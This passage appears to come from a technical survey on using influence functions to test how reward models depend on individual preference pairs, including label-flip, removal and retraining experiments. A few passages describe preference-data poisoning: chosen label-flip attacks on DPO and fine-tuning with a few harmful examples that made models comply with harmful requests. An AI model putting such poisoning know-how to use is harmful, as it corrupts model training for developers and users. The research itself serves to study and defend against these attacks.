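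Influence scores also did better than asking a language model which response was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, they beat GPT-4o by 5.3% on length bias and 14.8% on sycophancy, and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 25.6% and 11.9%.

The detector is still imprecise. Catching 80% of the 984 reversed labels in the length experiment means flagging about 5,500 pairs, six in seven of which do not have reversed labels.

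The results also depend heavily on the validation set. With validation pairs in which the *longer* response had won, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, about what reversing the ranking would give. So the scores largely sort pairs by whether their labels favor length. But they contain more information than that, because a simple rule that flags every pair whose longer response won would have an AUC of only about 0.67. It would catch all the reversed labels but also flag roughly two thirds of the others. The validation set can be small, since about 50 pairs were enough for length bias, but it should resemble the training data. With short winning responses from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was only 0.620.

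Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the team repeated the scoring with HH-RLHF's original labels. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 pairs flagged as most harmful and 100 random pairs without seeing the labels. In the length experiment, they disagreed with the label on 47 of the flagged pairs, agreed on 38, and called the other 15 ties. They disagreed with the label on 13 of the random pairs. In the sycophancy experiment, they disagreed with 55 flagged labels and 33 random ones, a much smaller relative difference.

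Min and colleagues also simulated a labeler who gave the wrong weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They used influence scores on 432 expert-labeled pairs to correct the weights. The labeler's agreement with the expert, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. So changing many labels can have little effect on a conclusion about accuracy.

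### Why good detection does not validate a drop test

A detector only has to rank bad labels near the top of a list, so multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the AUC at 0.800. A drop test also depends on the size of the scores. Suppose a conclusion fails once the validation loss rises by 0.02, and the scores predict that dropping 150 pairs will raise it by 0.03. If the scores are 80% too large, as in the one-parameter DataInf example, the corrected prediction is a rise of 0.017, and the conclusion still holds.

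Kwon and colleagues saw this difference when they reversed 20% of the labels in four datasets and used influence scores to find the reversed ones. DataInf found them about as well as the exact inverse did, and sometimes better, even though its scores matched the exact ones only loosely. They suggest that the exact scores may do worse because a correct label can also be very influential when the example is ambiguous. A drop test has to find such labels, even though a good detector of reversed labels would give them low scores.

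A detector also evaluates each pair separately, so its AUC wouldn't reveal masking. A hundred near-duplicate pairs could each rank correctly even if their scores greatly underestimated the effect of dropping them all together.

The two tasks also often use opposite ends of the ranking. Bad labels tend to be among the pairs that raise the validation loss, but an analyst trying to overturn the conclusion that a reward model is good drops the pairs that lower that loss most. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared the rankings from conjugate gradients and from plain dot products of gradients. The two methods largely agreed on the most harmful pairs, but they agreed on the most helpful ones hardly more often than chance. Success at finding harmful pairs is therefore weak evidence that a method can find helpful ones.

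Min and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the error of their scores, because computing exact influence is infeasible for a model of that size. They relied instead on results such as the detection rates. When they flipped the pairs with the most harmful scores and retrained the reward model, accuracy on the concise validation pairs rose. But they did not report how large a change the scores had predicted, and a drop test requires comparing the predicted change with the actual one.

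## What happens when pairs are removed or flipped and the reward model is retrained?

A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that removed or flipped fewer than 1% of preference pairs, chosen by influence score, and then retrained a neural reward model. If one exists, it is probably in security research on poisoned preference data. The closest experiments changed 2% to 90% of the pairs, and most were meant to improve a model rather than overturn a conclusion about it.

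### Removing the most helpful pairs

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ranked training pairs by influence, removed a share from one end of the ranking, and retrained a small Llama reward model from the same starting point. Their pairs came from TL;DR, a public dataset in which people compared two summaries of the same text. To save compute, they kept only the pairs with at least one very short summary, about 8,500, and deleted the original texts, so the reward model predicted people's preferences from the summaries alone.

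They ranked the pairs once by conjugate-gradient influence scores and once by plain dot products of gradients, which they call gradient similarity. They measured accuracy on 1,000 test pairs.

Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence scores, about 850, raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and no other share gave a larger gain. The gain over training on all pairs was not statistically significant, and the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs is about 1.5 points. Removing the pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most harmful did about as well as removing pairs at random.

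A drop test would usually remove the most helpful pairs first. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% of pairs (about 2,550) rated most helpful by gradient similarity, accuracy fell to chance. When they instead removed the 30% with the most helpful influence scores, accuracy was about 56%. If the conclusion being tested is that the reward model ranks summaries better than chance, only the first removal overturned it.

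The set of pairs chosen with the cruder score did more damage, so an analyst who had tried only the influence scores would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that helpful pairs lie where the loss is nearly flat, so that the inverse Hessian is close to the identity and correcting for curvature adds nothing. But if that were true, the two rankings would agree on the helpful pairs, and they hardly agreed there at all. Noise from the small random batches used to compute the influence scores seems at least as likely a cause. They used one small dataset and mention no repeat runs with other random seeds, so the difference between the methods might not replicate.

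Because the scores were already computed, a test at 1% would have taken one more training run, without the top 85 pairs. Detecting the effect would have been harder, because a change in accuracy of less than about three points on 1,000 test pairs is difficult to tell from noise. The held-out loss or a particular score gap would therefore have been a better φ than accuracy.

### Flipping pairs by influence score

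Min and colleagues ran the closest thing to a flip test. They took the dataset with 984 planted length errors, flipped the labels with the most harmful influence scores, and retrained their 8-billion-parameter reward model. They then tested the model on validation pairs in which the preferred response was the shorter one ("concise") or the longer one ("verbose").

| Labels flipped before retraining | Accuracy on concise pairs | Accuracy on verbose pairs |
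|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 492 (3.28%) | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| 984 (6.56%) | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 1,476 (9.84%) | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| The 984 planted errors, restored | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Before any flips, the reward model did no better than chance on the concise pairs. After 492 flips, its accuracy was more than four standard errors above chance, so flipping about 3% of the labels changed the conclusion. Each further 492 flips raised accuracy by nearly the same amount. At that rate, flipping 150 pairs, or 1% of the data, would move accuracy by about 1.4 points, and possibly more because the pairs with the highest scores are flipped first.

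The last row is a partial control. Restoring the planted errors also takes 984 flips, and it raised accuracy on the concise pairs by 8.6 points, against 9.4 points for the 984 flips chosen by influence. Min and colleagues think the chosen flips also removed some length bias that was in HH-RLHF from the start. The difference could also arise because the chosen flips partly fit these particular validation pairs, which were used both to compute the influence scores and to measure accuracy. There was no run with 984 random flips.

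Accuracy in the verbose column was below 50% in every run, including the one with the planted errors restored. This is odd, because a reward model trained on labels that favor longer responses should do well when the longer response is right.

The sycophancy version of the experiment had the smallest budget. Flipping 2.09% of the labels, about 314, raised accuracy on the less sycophantic validation pairs from 55.6% to 62.0%. That set has only 171 pairs, so the gain is 11 more correct pairs. Doubling the number of flips brought no further gain, but tripling it raised accuracy to 71.9%.

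### Random flips shrink the gaps first

Reward models can tolerate far more random flips. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, for several datasets and model sizes. Wu's random flips, mentioned at the start, also had little effect on accuracy at first, but they shrank the average score gap much sooner. The gap halved at 16.3% wrong labels for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and at 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

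Some algebra explains why the gap reacts so much sooner than the accuracy. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and someone flips a random share s of all labels. The labels then favor A with probability

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

As long as s is below 50%, p′ is on the same side of ½ as p. A reward model that fitted these probabilities perfectly would keep every pair in the same order and only shrink the gaps. For a pair with p = 0.95, the gap is 2.94 with clean labels and 1.41, slightly less than half as large, with 16.3% of the labels wrong.

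Halving the gap requires flipping at most s = 25% of the labels, and pairs with p close to ½ need about that much. Gemma's 32.6% exceeds this limit, so its gaps must depend on something besides the label frequencies. Wu trained each model for only one epoch, which may not have been enough to reach the best fit.

With limited data, random flips also add noise, and the size of the effect depends on the dataset. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark.

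| Training data | No flips | 20% random flips | 40% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

The model trained on HH-RLHF lost about two points at 40%. The one trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, lost more than 14 points at 20%. Tolerance measured on a noisy dataset may therefore not apply to a clean one.

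### Changed orderings behind a steady average

Accuracy also changed less than the ordering of individual pairs. With 10% of the labels wrong, Wu found that accuracy fell by just 0.9 points, but 11.3% of the 8,552 test pairs changed order relative to the model trained on the original labels. That would mean about 520 pairs went from correct to incorrect and about 445 went the other way, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

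| Random wrong labels | Accuracy lost | Test pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

The flips would have reversed a team's conclusion about which of two responses scores higher for 11.3% of test pairs, but they wouldn't have affected a conclusion that accuracy is above 60%. Some of those reversals probably have nothing to do with the labels, because two models trained on identical labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, though Wu doesn't report how many.

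These changes matter when a developer uses the reward model to pick responses. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and rescored the selected responses with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. But the corrupted models' own scores for the selected responses still rose with the number of responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

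### Why chosen flips are different

Flipping labels at random reveals little about the effect of flipping deliberately chosen ones. In the invented dataset from the discussion of linear heads, flipping three chosen labels among the ten accuracy pairs reverses the learned preference for accuracy. If we instead flip 100 of the 1,000 labels at random, we flip only one accuracy pair on average, and the preference reverses about 2% of the time.

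Even a successful reversal would barely change the average. Suppose 1% of the held-out pairs also depend on which response is more accurate. If the reversal lowers the model's score on those pairs from 70% to 30%, its overall score drops from 70% to 69.6%.

Flips that follow a pattern can also do more harm, even without an adversary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for p′ but lets the flip probability depend on the pair. If annotators get a certain kind of pair wrong more than half the time, p′ crosses ½ for that kind, and a model that fits the labels well learns the reverse preference for those pairs, even with more data of the same kind.

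To simulate this, Xu and colleagues computed a flip score from features such as the lengths of the two responses and reversed the label of every pair whose score exceeded a threshold. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with DPO and checked whether its implied reward ordered clean test pairs correctly. The table shows their results on HH_Golden, a dataset in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. The third column gives the calculated accuracy of a model that had learned to reproduce the flips on the test pairs, assuming that test pairs meet the flip criterion as often as training pairs do.

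| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Accuracy if the model had learned the flips | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 26.9% |

The observed accuracies are close to the calculated ones, which suggests that the model largely learned the flipping rule. Random flips follow no rule, so an ideal model would average them out. Xu and colleagues also trained models with a loss that estimates each pair's flip probability from the response lengths and corrects for it. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy with this loss was still 98.8%, so the information in the flipped pairs wasn't lost. The main results don't include random flips on the same data, so they don't allow a direct comparison between random and rule-based flips.

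The win rate is the share of the model's answers after DPO that another language model judged better than its answers before DPO, with ties counting as half. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by five points and the win rate fell from 87% to 34%. DPO training therefore improved the model with the original labels but not with the flipped ones, which would have been hard to predict from the drop in accuracy alone.

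An attacker would choose flips even more carefully. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that these attacks are practical because they don't require adding many new pairs to a dataset. The paper studies log-linear DPO, a simplified case in which the features are fixed. In this case, flipping a pair shifts its gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, just as the leaderboard formula for a flip didn't depend on p. An attacker who knows the features could therefore calculate each flip's direct effect on the gradient before training starts.

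### Training on graded subsets

Other experiments sort the pairs by some measure of quality and train on one part at a time, which amounts to a drop test that removes a very large share of the pairs. In 2024, Wang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into ten equal groups by the average score gap across their ten reward models, then trained a new reward model on each group alone.

The two groups with the lowest gaps produced models that did worse than random guessing on the validation set. The next two produced models at about chance, and the other six produced useful ones. The group with the largest gaps did not produce the best model. Training loss on that group fell quickly to almost zero while validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues think the model learned superficial patterns.

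Reversing the labels in the two worst groups improved the models, so those pairs were informative but had been labeled backwards. *RLTHF* (2025) did the same on a larger scale, reversing the labels that its model disagreed with, about 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. DPO then gave better results than with the original labels.

An experiment by Wu seems to contradict this. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, first for the pairs with the smallest margins and then, separately, for those with the largest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the order of 40% of test pairs, while flipping the large-margin pairs left the signal mostly intact and changed the order of 23%. Wu doesn't explain how the margins were measured, so it is hard to say which pairs are dangerous to flip. If "smallest" includes negative margins, the flips should have corrected many wrong labels,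 as they did for Wang and colleagues, but if it means closest to zero, they should mostly have reversed near-ties. The experiment does show that the same number of flips can have very different effects depending on which pairs are flipped.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues sorted pairs by how their loss behaved during training. "Robust" pairs had a low loss throughout, "non-robust" pairs had a high loss and low accuracy, and "ambiguous" pairs had a loss that varied a lot. For each type, they trained a reward model on half the dataset, used it to train a language model, and had GPT-4 compare the language model's answers with reference answers. The results below are for the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

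| Reward model's training data | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| Everything | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% | 30.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% | 47.4% |

With all the data, the language model won more comparisons than it lost. With only the non-robust or the ambiguous half, it lost more than it won, so removing a chosen half of the data reversed the conclusion. On the harmlessness part, wins outnumbered losses in all four cases. Zhang, Jing and colleagues didn't include a random half for comparison, so the worse results may come partly from having less data. That can't be the only cause, though, because the robust half did better than the full dataset.

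### When the pairs are graded by influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to a drop test in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They sorted 5,000 pairs by influence on a validation set, using a calculation that ignores curvature, as gradient similarity does. After some initial training on all the pairs, they continued with only the least helpful, the middle or the most helpful third. They trained language models by DPO instead of training a separate reward model.

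The middle third worked best. With the least helpful third, the loss on held-out pairs rose and the average score gap fell below zero. With the most helpful third, the held-out loss fell at first and then rose, while the average gap kept growing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that the gaps of a few pairs became very large while those of many others shrank. Widening the gap on a pair that is already clearly in order barely lowers the loss, so the shrinking gaps had more effect on it. An analyst who used the average gap as φ would conclude that this third was helping, while one who used the loss would eventually conclude that it was hurting.

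When Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied a less compute-intensive version of their rule to several language models, it also kept different pairs for each model, with more overlap within model families than between them. A small set of pairs that decides the result for one reward model may therefore have little effect on another trained on the same data.

Outside reward modeling, removing a few training examples has changed what a neural network learned. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behavior to its training data, includes language models trained on planted false facts, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each affected entity made the models repeat the false facts less often. A fact about one entity may depend on very few examples, much as the preference for accuracy depended on ten pairs in the invented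 dataset. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a conclusion about a rare kind of answer, such as whether it prefers a correct drug dosage to a confident wrong one. Small removals seem more likely to overturn such a conclusion than one about average accuracy.

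## Why do linear influence estimates fail in neural networks?

For a neural network, an influence score comes from the same short calculation as for a regression. Write R for the average training loss over N pairs and g for the gradient of one pair's loss. If we drop that pair and train again, training should end where the gradient of the remaining loss is zero. As long as the parameters move only a small distance Δ, the gradient of R changes by about HΔ, so

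∇R + HΔ − g/N ≈ 0

and therefore

Δ ≈ H⁻¹g/N − H⁻¹∇R

When training has converged, ∇R is zero and only the first term remains. That term is the influence formula, with H as the average Hessian.

The calculation relies on five assumptions. Regressions usually come close to satisfying them, but a neural network can violate all five.

- There is only one optimum. A Bradley–Terry fit ends at the same scores wherever it starts. A network with more parameters than training examples has many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and the random starting weights and the order of the data decide which set it reaches. The formula describes a small step from the current weights, but a network trained again from scratch may end up far away from them.
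- Training has finished. Developers often stop early to save compute or to avoid overfitting, which leaves ∇R different from zero. Take a single parameter θ with R = (θ − 1)²/2, and stop training at θ = 0.9. Finishing the training would move θ by 0.1, while dropping one of 10,000 examples with a gradient of 1 moves the optimum by only 0.0001. If the retrained model trains for longer than the original did, the extra training swamps the effect of the drop.
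- The Hessian has an inverse. The flat and downward-curving directions described earlier leave the formula undefined for a network, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out. The usual substitute is the Gauss–Newton matrix. For a preference pair, it keeps the term p(1 − p) ∇gap ∇gapᵀ and discards the one with ∇²gap, so it never curves downwards. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that adding damping to it always produces an invertible matrix.
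- The change is small. The formula uses the gradient and the Hessian at the current weights, but both change as the weights move.
- Effects add up. A drop test sums the scores of the pairs it removes, which ignores masking among similar pairs.

### One loss in a hundred comparisons

The formula can fail for a large change even when the original fit is well behaved. Suppose A beat B in 99 of 100 comparisons. The fitted score gap is log 99, or about 4.6, and the model gives B's single win a probability of 0.01. The total Hessian is 100 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99. Under the formula, dropping B's win should widen the gap by 0.99/0.99 = 1.0, to about 5.6.

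In the remaining data, however, A has won all 99 comparisons. Widening the gap now always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it. The formula predicts a change of 1.0, but the exact change is infinite.

The repairs that helped with regressions don't help here. The dropped comparison has a leverage of only 0.01, so its position doesn't look unusual. Removing it from the Hessian with a one-step Newton estimate only changes the result from 1.0 to 1.01. The error arises because a linear estimate assumes constant curvature, while the actual curvature shrinks as the gap grows. Each comparison adds 0.0099 to the Hessian at a gap of 4.6, but only 0.0037 at 5.6.

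For the other 99 comparisons, the same fit estimates the effect of a drop almost exactly. It predicts that dropping one of A's wins narrows the gap by 0.0101, and the exact figure is 0.0102. The estimate for flipping one of these wins is too large. The formula predicts that the gap falls by 1.01, but it falls by only 0.70, to log(98/2) = 3.89. A single fit can therefore produce estimates that are nearly exact, too large or infinitely too small, depending on which comparison the analyst changes and whether the change is a drop or a flip.

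A reward model that orders all its training pairs correctly is like A with 99 wins, because scaling up the weights of its linear head always lowers the loss. If it orders nearly all of them correctly, only the few pairs that contradict the rest keep the gaps finite. Those pairs have the largest factor 1 − p, so a drop test is especially likely to pick them.

How close real reward models come to this depends on the data. Wang and colleagues' reward models fitted the tenth of HH-RLHF with the largest gaps almost perfectly, but not the full dataset. Margin-based and agreement-based selection both remove the pairs that contradict the others, so the problem is probably worse for filtered data than for raw data.

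### What a penalty or early stopping changes

A penalty on large scores makes the optimum finite. For the table, we add λ × gap²/2 to the example's total loss, fit the gap, and then drop B's only win.

| λ | Gap with all comparisons | Predicted widening | Actual widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 4.55 | 0.95 | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | 4.24 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

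With λ = 1, the estimate is within 10% of the true value, but the penalty also lowers A's fitted chance of winning from 99% to about 96%.

The penalty can make the reward model more stable only if it is applied during training. Damping, which an analyst may need to compute the scores, adds the same constant to the Hessian but doesn't change the trained model. In the example without a penalty, damping of 0.1 lowers the predicted change from 1.00 to 0.91, while the exact change remains infinite.

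Early stopping also keeps the gap finite, but then the effect of the drop depends on when training stops. If we drop B's win and continue gradient descent in small steps from a gap of 4.6, reaching 6.6 takes 3.7 times as much training as reaching 5.6, and reaching 7.6 takes 11 times as much. So dropping the comparison could widen the gap by 1, 2 or 3. A refit should use the original stopping rule, and its result applies only to that rule.

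### Dropping many examples at once

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the estimates fail by dropping groups of similar examples. They used penalized logistic regression on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 training examples. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. Some groups shared a feature or formed a cluster, and others contained examples that all pushed the loss on a test point in the same direction.

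The predicted effects were often far from the actual ones, and usually too small. But their rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99, so the groups with the largest predicted effects also tended to have the largest actual effects. This strongly supports using the scores to choose which set to drop, even when the predicted change is wrong.

However, this support comes from a favorable setting in which every model had a penalty and a single optimum, and the correlation rose as the penalty grew. The team also constructed cases in which the relationship between predicted and actual effects does not hold, and concluded that real datasets must have some property that usually prevents this.

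Their bound on the error of the one-step Newton estimate shows why the penalty matters. If k is the number of examples dropped, λ the penalty and s the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction, the bound is proportional to

k² / (s + λ)³

Doubling the number of dropped examples makes the bound four times as large, and halving s + λ makes it eight times as large. The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. Even if it did, it would give no guarantee for a network with flat directions and no penalty, because s + λ would be zero.

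Including the next term of the expansion, which accounts for interactions between the dropped examples, might improve the estimates. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) found that this improved their correlation with actual effects, but again for linear models.

### The dispute over fragility

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from statistics to neural networks. Koh and Liang argued that the estimates "can still provide valuable information" when the theory breaks down. Their successful test on a deep network used an image classifier with only 2,600 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) examined whether the estimates would work as well for larger networks.

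They first trained a network on measurements of iris flowers. It had one hidden layer of five units, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They then dropped one flower at a time, continued training from the fitted weights, and compared the actual change in the loss on a test flower with the estimate. For the most influential sixth of the flowers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, and 0.51 without it.

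They repeated the test with larger networks, all trained with weight decay, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows the rank correlations for the 40 training images with the most influence on the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
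| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Weight decay didn't reliably improve the estimates, since ResNet18 reached a correlation of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 without it. For the small MNIST network, the correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92. It was much lower for training images with modest scores than for the most influential ones. This matters less for a drop test than for most other uses, because a drop test needs only the top of the ranking.

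On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable at this scale. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. No influence formula could have accurately predicted the effect of one image with that much noise. They suggested measuring the effect of groups of images instead, which is what a drop test does.

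Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the accuracy of the estimates, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. They also criticized the way researchers check influence scores:

- A rank correlation can hide large errors. Two of their networks both reached about 0.85, but only in one of them did the estimated changes match the actual changes, apart from a common scale.
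- Continuing to train from the fitted weights may not stay near the original optimum. The test loss settled smoothly for the iris network but jumped around for a network trained on MNIST, which suggests that training had left the minimum where the scores were computed.
- Single examples matter less in larger datasets. Dropping one of 150 flowers removes 0.7% of the data, while dropping one MNIST image removes less than 0.002%.

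These objections weaken the evidence against influence scores but provide little evidence that the scores work. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues also found that the estimates became much less accurate as networks grew, and only a small fully connected network had a significant correlation. The two teams therefore disagree more about why the estimates fail than about whether they do. For a drop test, the point about rank correlations matters most, because the test depends on the size of the estimates as well as their order.

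### An accurate answer to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out to explain the mismatch. They changed the retraining procedure one step at a time until it became the influence formula, and measured how much the network's outputs changed at each step:

1. Train without the example, from the same random starting weights as before.
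2. Start from the trained weights instead.
3. Add a penalty for moving away from those weights, which has the same effect as damping.
4. Replace the labels with the network's own current predictions, so that no unfinished training continues.
5. Replace the network and its loss with their local approximations.
6. Solve the resulting equations with a fast approximate method.

Steps 5 and 6 are errors in the mathematical sense: linearization error and solver error. Steps 2 to 4 change the question. The result of step 4, which the team calls the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), is the set of weights θ that minimizes

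(1/N) Σ D_i(θ) − (1/N) × (loss on the dropped example) + (λ/2) |θ − θ_s|²

θ_s is the vector of trained weights, and D_i measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from its current value. The formula describes a network that partly unlearns one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights nearly unchanged.

The team tested models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer, deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each model. In logistic regression with a penalty, all the differences were small. In the networks, the three changes to the question accounted for most of the mismatch, and for most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller. Unfinished training contributed most for the transformer, which trained for only ten epochs.

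The table shows how well the influence estimates on MNIST correlated with the actual changes in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation is statistically significant only if its absolute value exceeds about 0.44, so the exact figures for retraining mean little, but their contrast with the last column is clear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the PBRF as a classical way to define influence without unrealistic assumptions.

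Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabeled examples, and better than retraining if the original model hadn't finished training, because retraining would mix in the effect of the extra steps. This defense is convincing for someone debugging a reward model they already have. But a drop test concerns a model trained without certain pairs, so the retrained model is the right comparison.

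Their evidence also comes mainly from single deletions. When they removed larger shares of a multilayer perceptron's training data, the linearization error rose sharply, and so did the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights. In the example with 100 comparisons, the shrinking curvature makes the influence formula inaccurate even as an estimate of the PBRF. With damping of 0.1, dropping B's win widens the gap by about 1.7 under the PBRF, but the influence formula gives 0.91.

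Changing the settings mostly trades one error for another. More damping keeps the weights close to where they were, which reduces linearization and solver error, but it moves the PBRF further from ordinary retraining. Stronger weight decay reduced every part of the mismatch, but it also meant training a different model.

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five problematic assumptions and found that most of them can be dealt with. The exception was that the weights of the original and altered models drift apart during training. This drift makes the scores less predictive as training goes on, even if both runs use the same random choices. They showed this on BERT, a language model, and on ResNet image classifiers. Fixing the random seed therefore removes one difference between two training runs but doesn't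 keep their weights as close as the formula assumes.

### Evidence from language models

Before 2023, researchers had computed influence scores only for networks with up to about 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did so for models with up to 52 billion. Its estimates were competitive with those of iterative methods that need much more computation. This suggests that the solver error is small, but both methods could agree on the formula's value and still be wrong about the effect of retraining.

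Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 examples from several categories. They checked whether the training example with the highest score for a test question came from the same category as the question. The table shows the results for Llama 2. "Similar hidden states" is a simple method that compares the model's internal representations of the training example and the test question, without using gradients.

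| Data | Categories | Plain gradients | LiSSA | DataInf | Similar hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in sentences | 5 | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammatical changes | 10 | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems | 10 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

On the first two datasets, plain gradients and LiSSA did little better than guessing. Another test mixed 20 harmful examples with more than ten times as many harmless ones. Models fine-tuned on the mixture complied with about 90% of harmful requests, but influence scores identified a harmful training example as the cause in only 0.1% to 7.3% of cases for Llama 2 and 10% to 21% for Mistral. Comparing hidden states identified one in at least 96% of cases.

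Sharing a category is an imperfect sign of influence, since an example of sadness could in principle teach a model to recognize joy. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on only the selected examples. For emotions and grammar, examples with similar hidden states produced better models than examples with high influence scores.

They offer three explanations, which are not equally convincing:

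- Damping swamps the Hessian. They argue that if a Hessian has low rank, meaning that most directions are flat, then the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ, so the scores reduce to plain gradients. This is true of the flat directions. In a direction with curvature 1 and λ = 0.1, the damped inverse is 0.91 and their approximation is 10. Gradients often point in curved directions, because each training example adds curvature along its own gradient. The explanation works only if that curvature is small compared with λ, which is most likely when the model fits its training data closely.
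- It is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the influence scores was unstable over the course of training, while that of the hidden states remained high.
- Parameter changes don't track behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless examples moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful ones made the model unsafe. This shows that distance is uninformative, but an influence score also uses direction, because it multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of φ.

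In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to establish which data mattered. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They found all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and trained a second model without them. For the largest model, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" in negative contexts lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

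They then took the test items that only the full model got right and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the relevant pattern or fact. To isolate that pattern or fact, they subtracted each sentence's influence on an incorrect version of the test item. With the largest model and the best of three methods, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". The share was up to 51% for word order in questions and for words such as "anymore", and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it reached 35% with the general text collection and 26% with Wikipedia.

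Many of the other high-scoring sentences were less directly relevant. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, matched the best influence method on word order in questions, and did worse on everything else.

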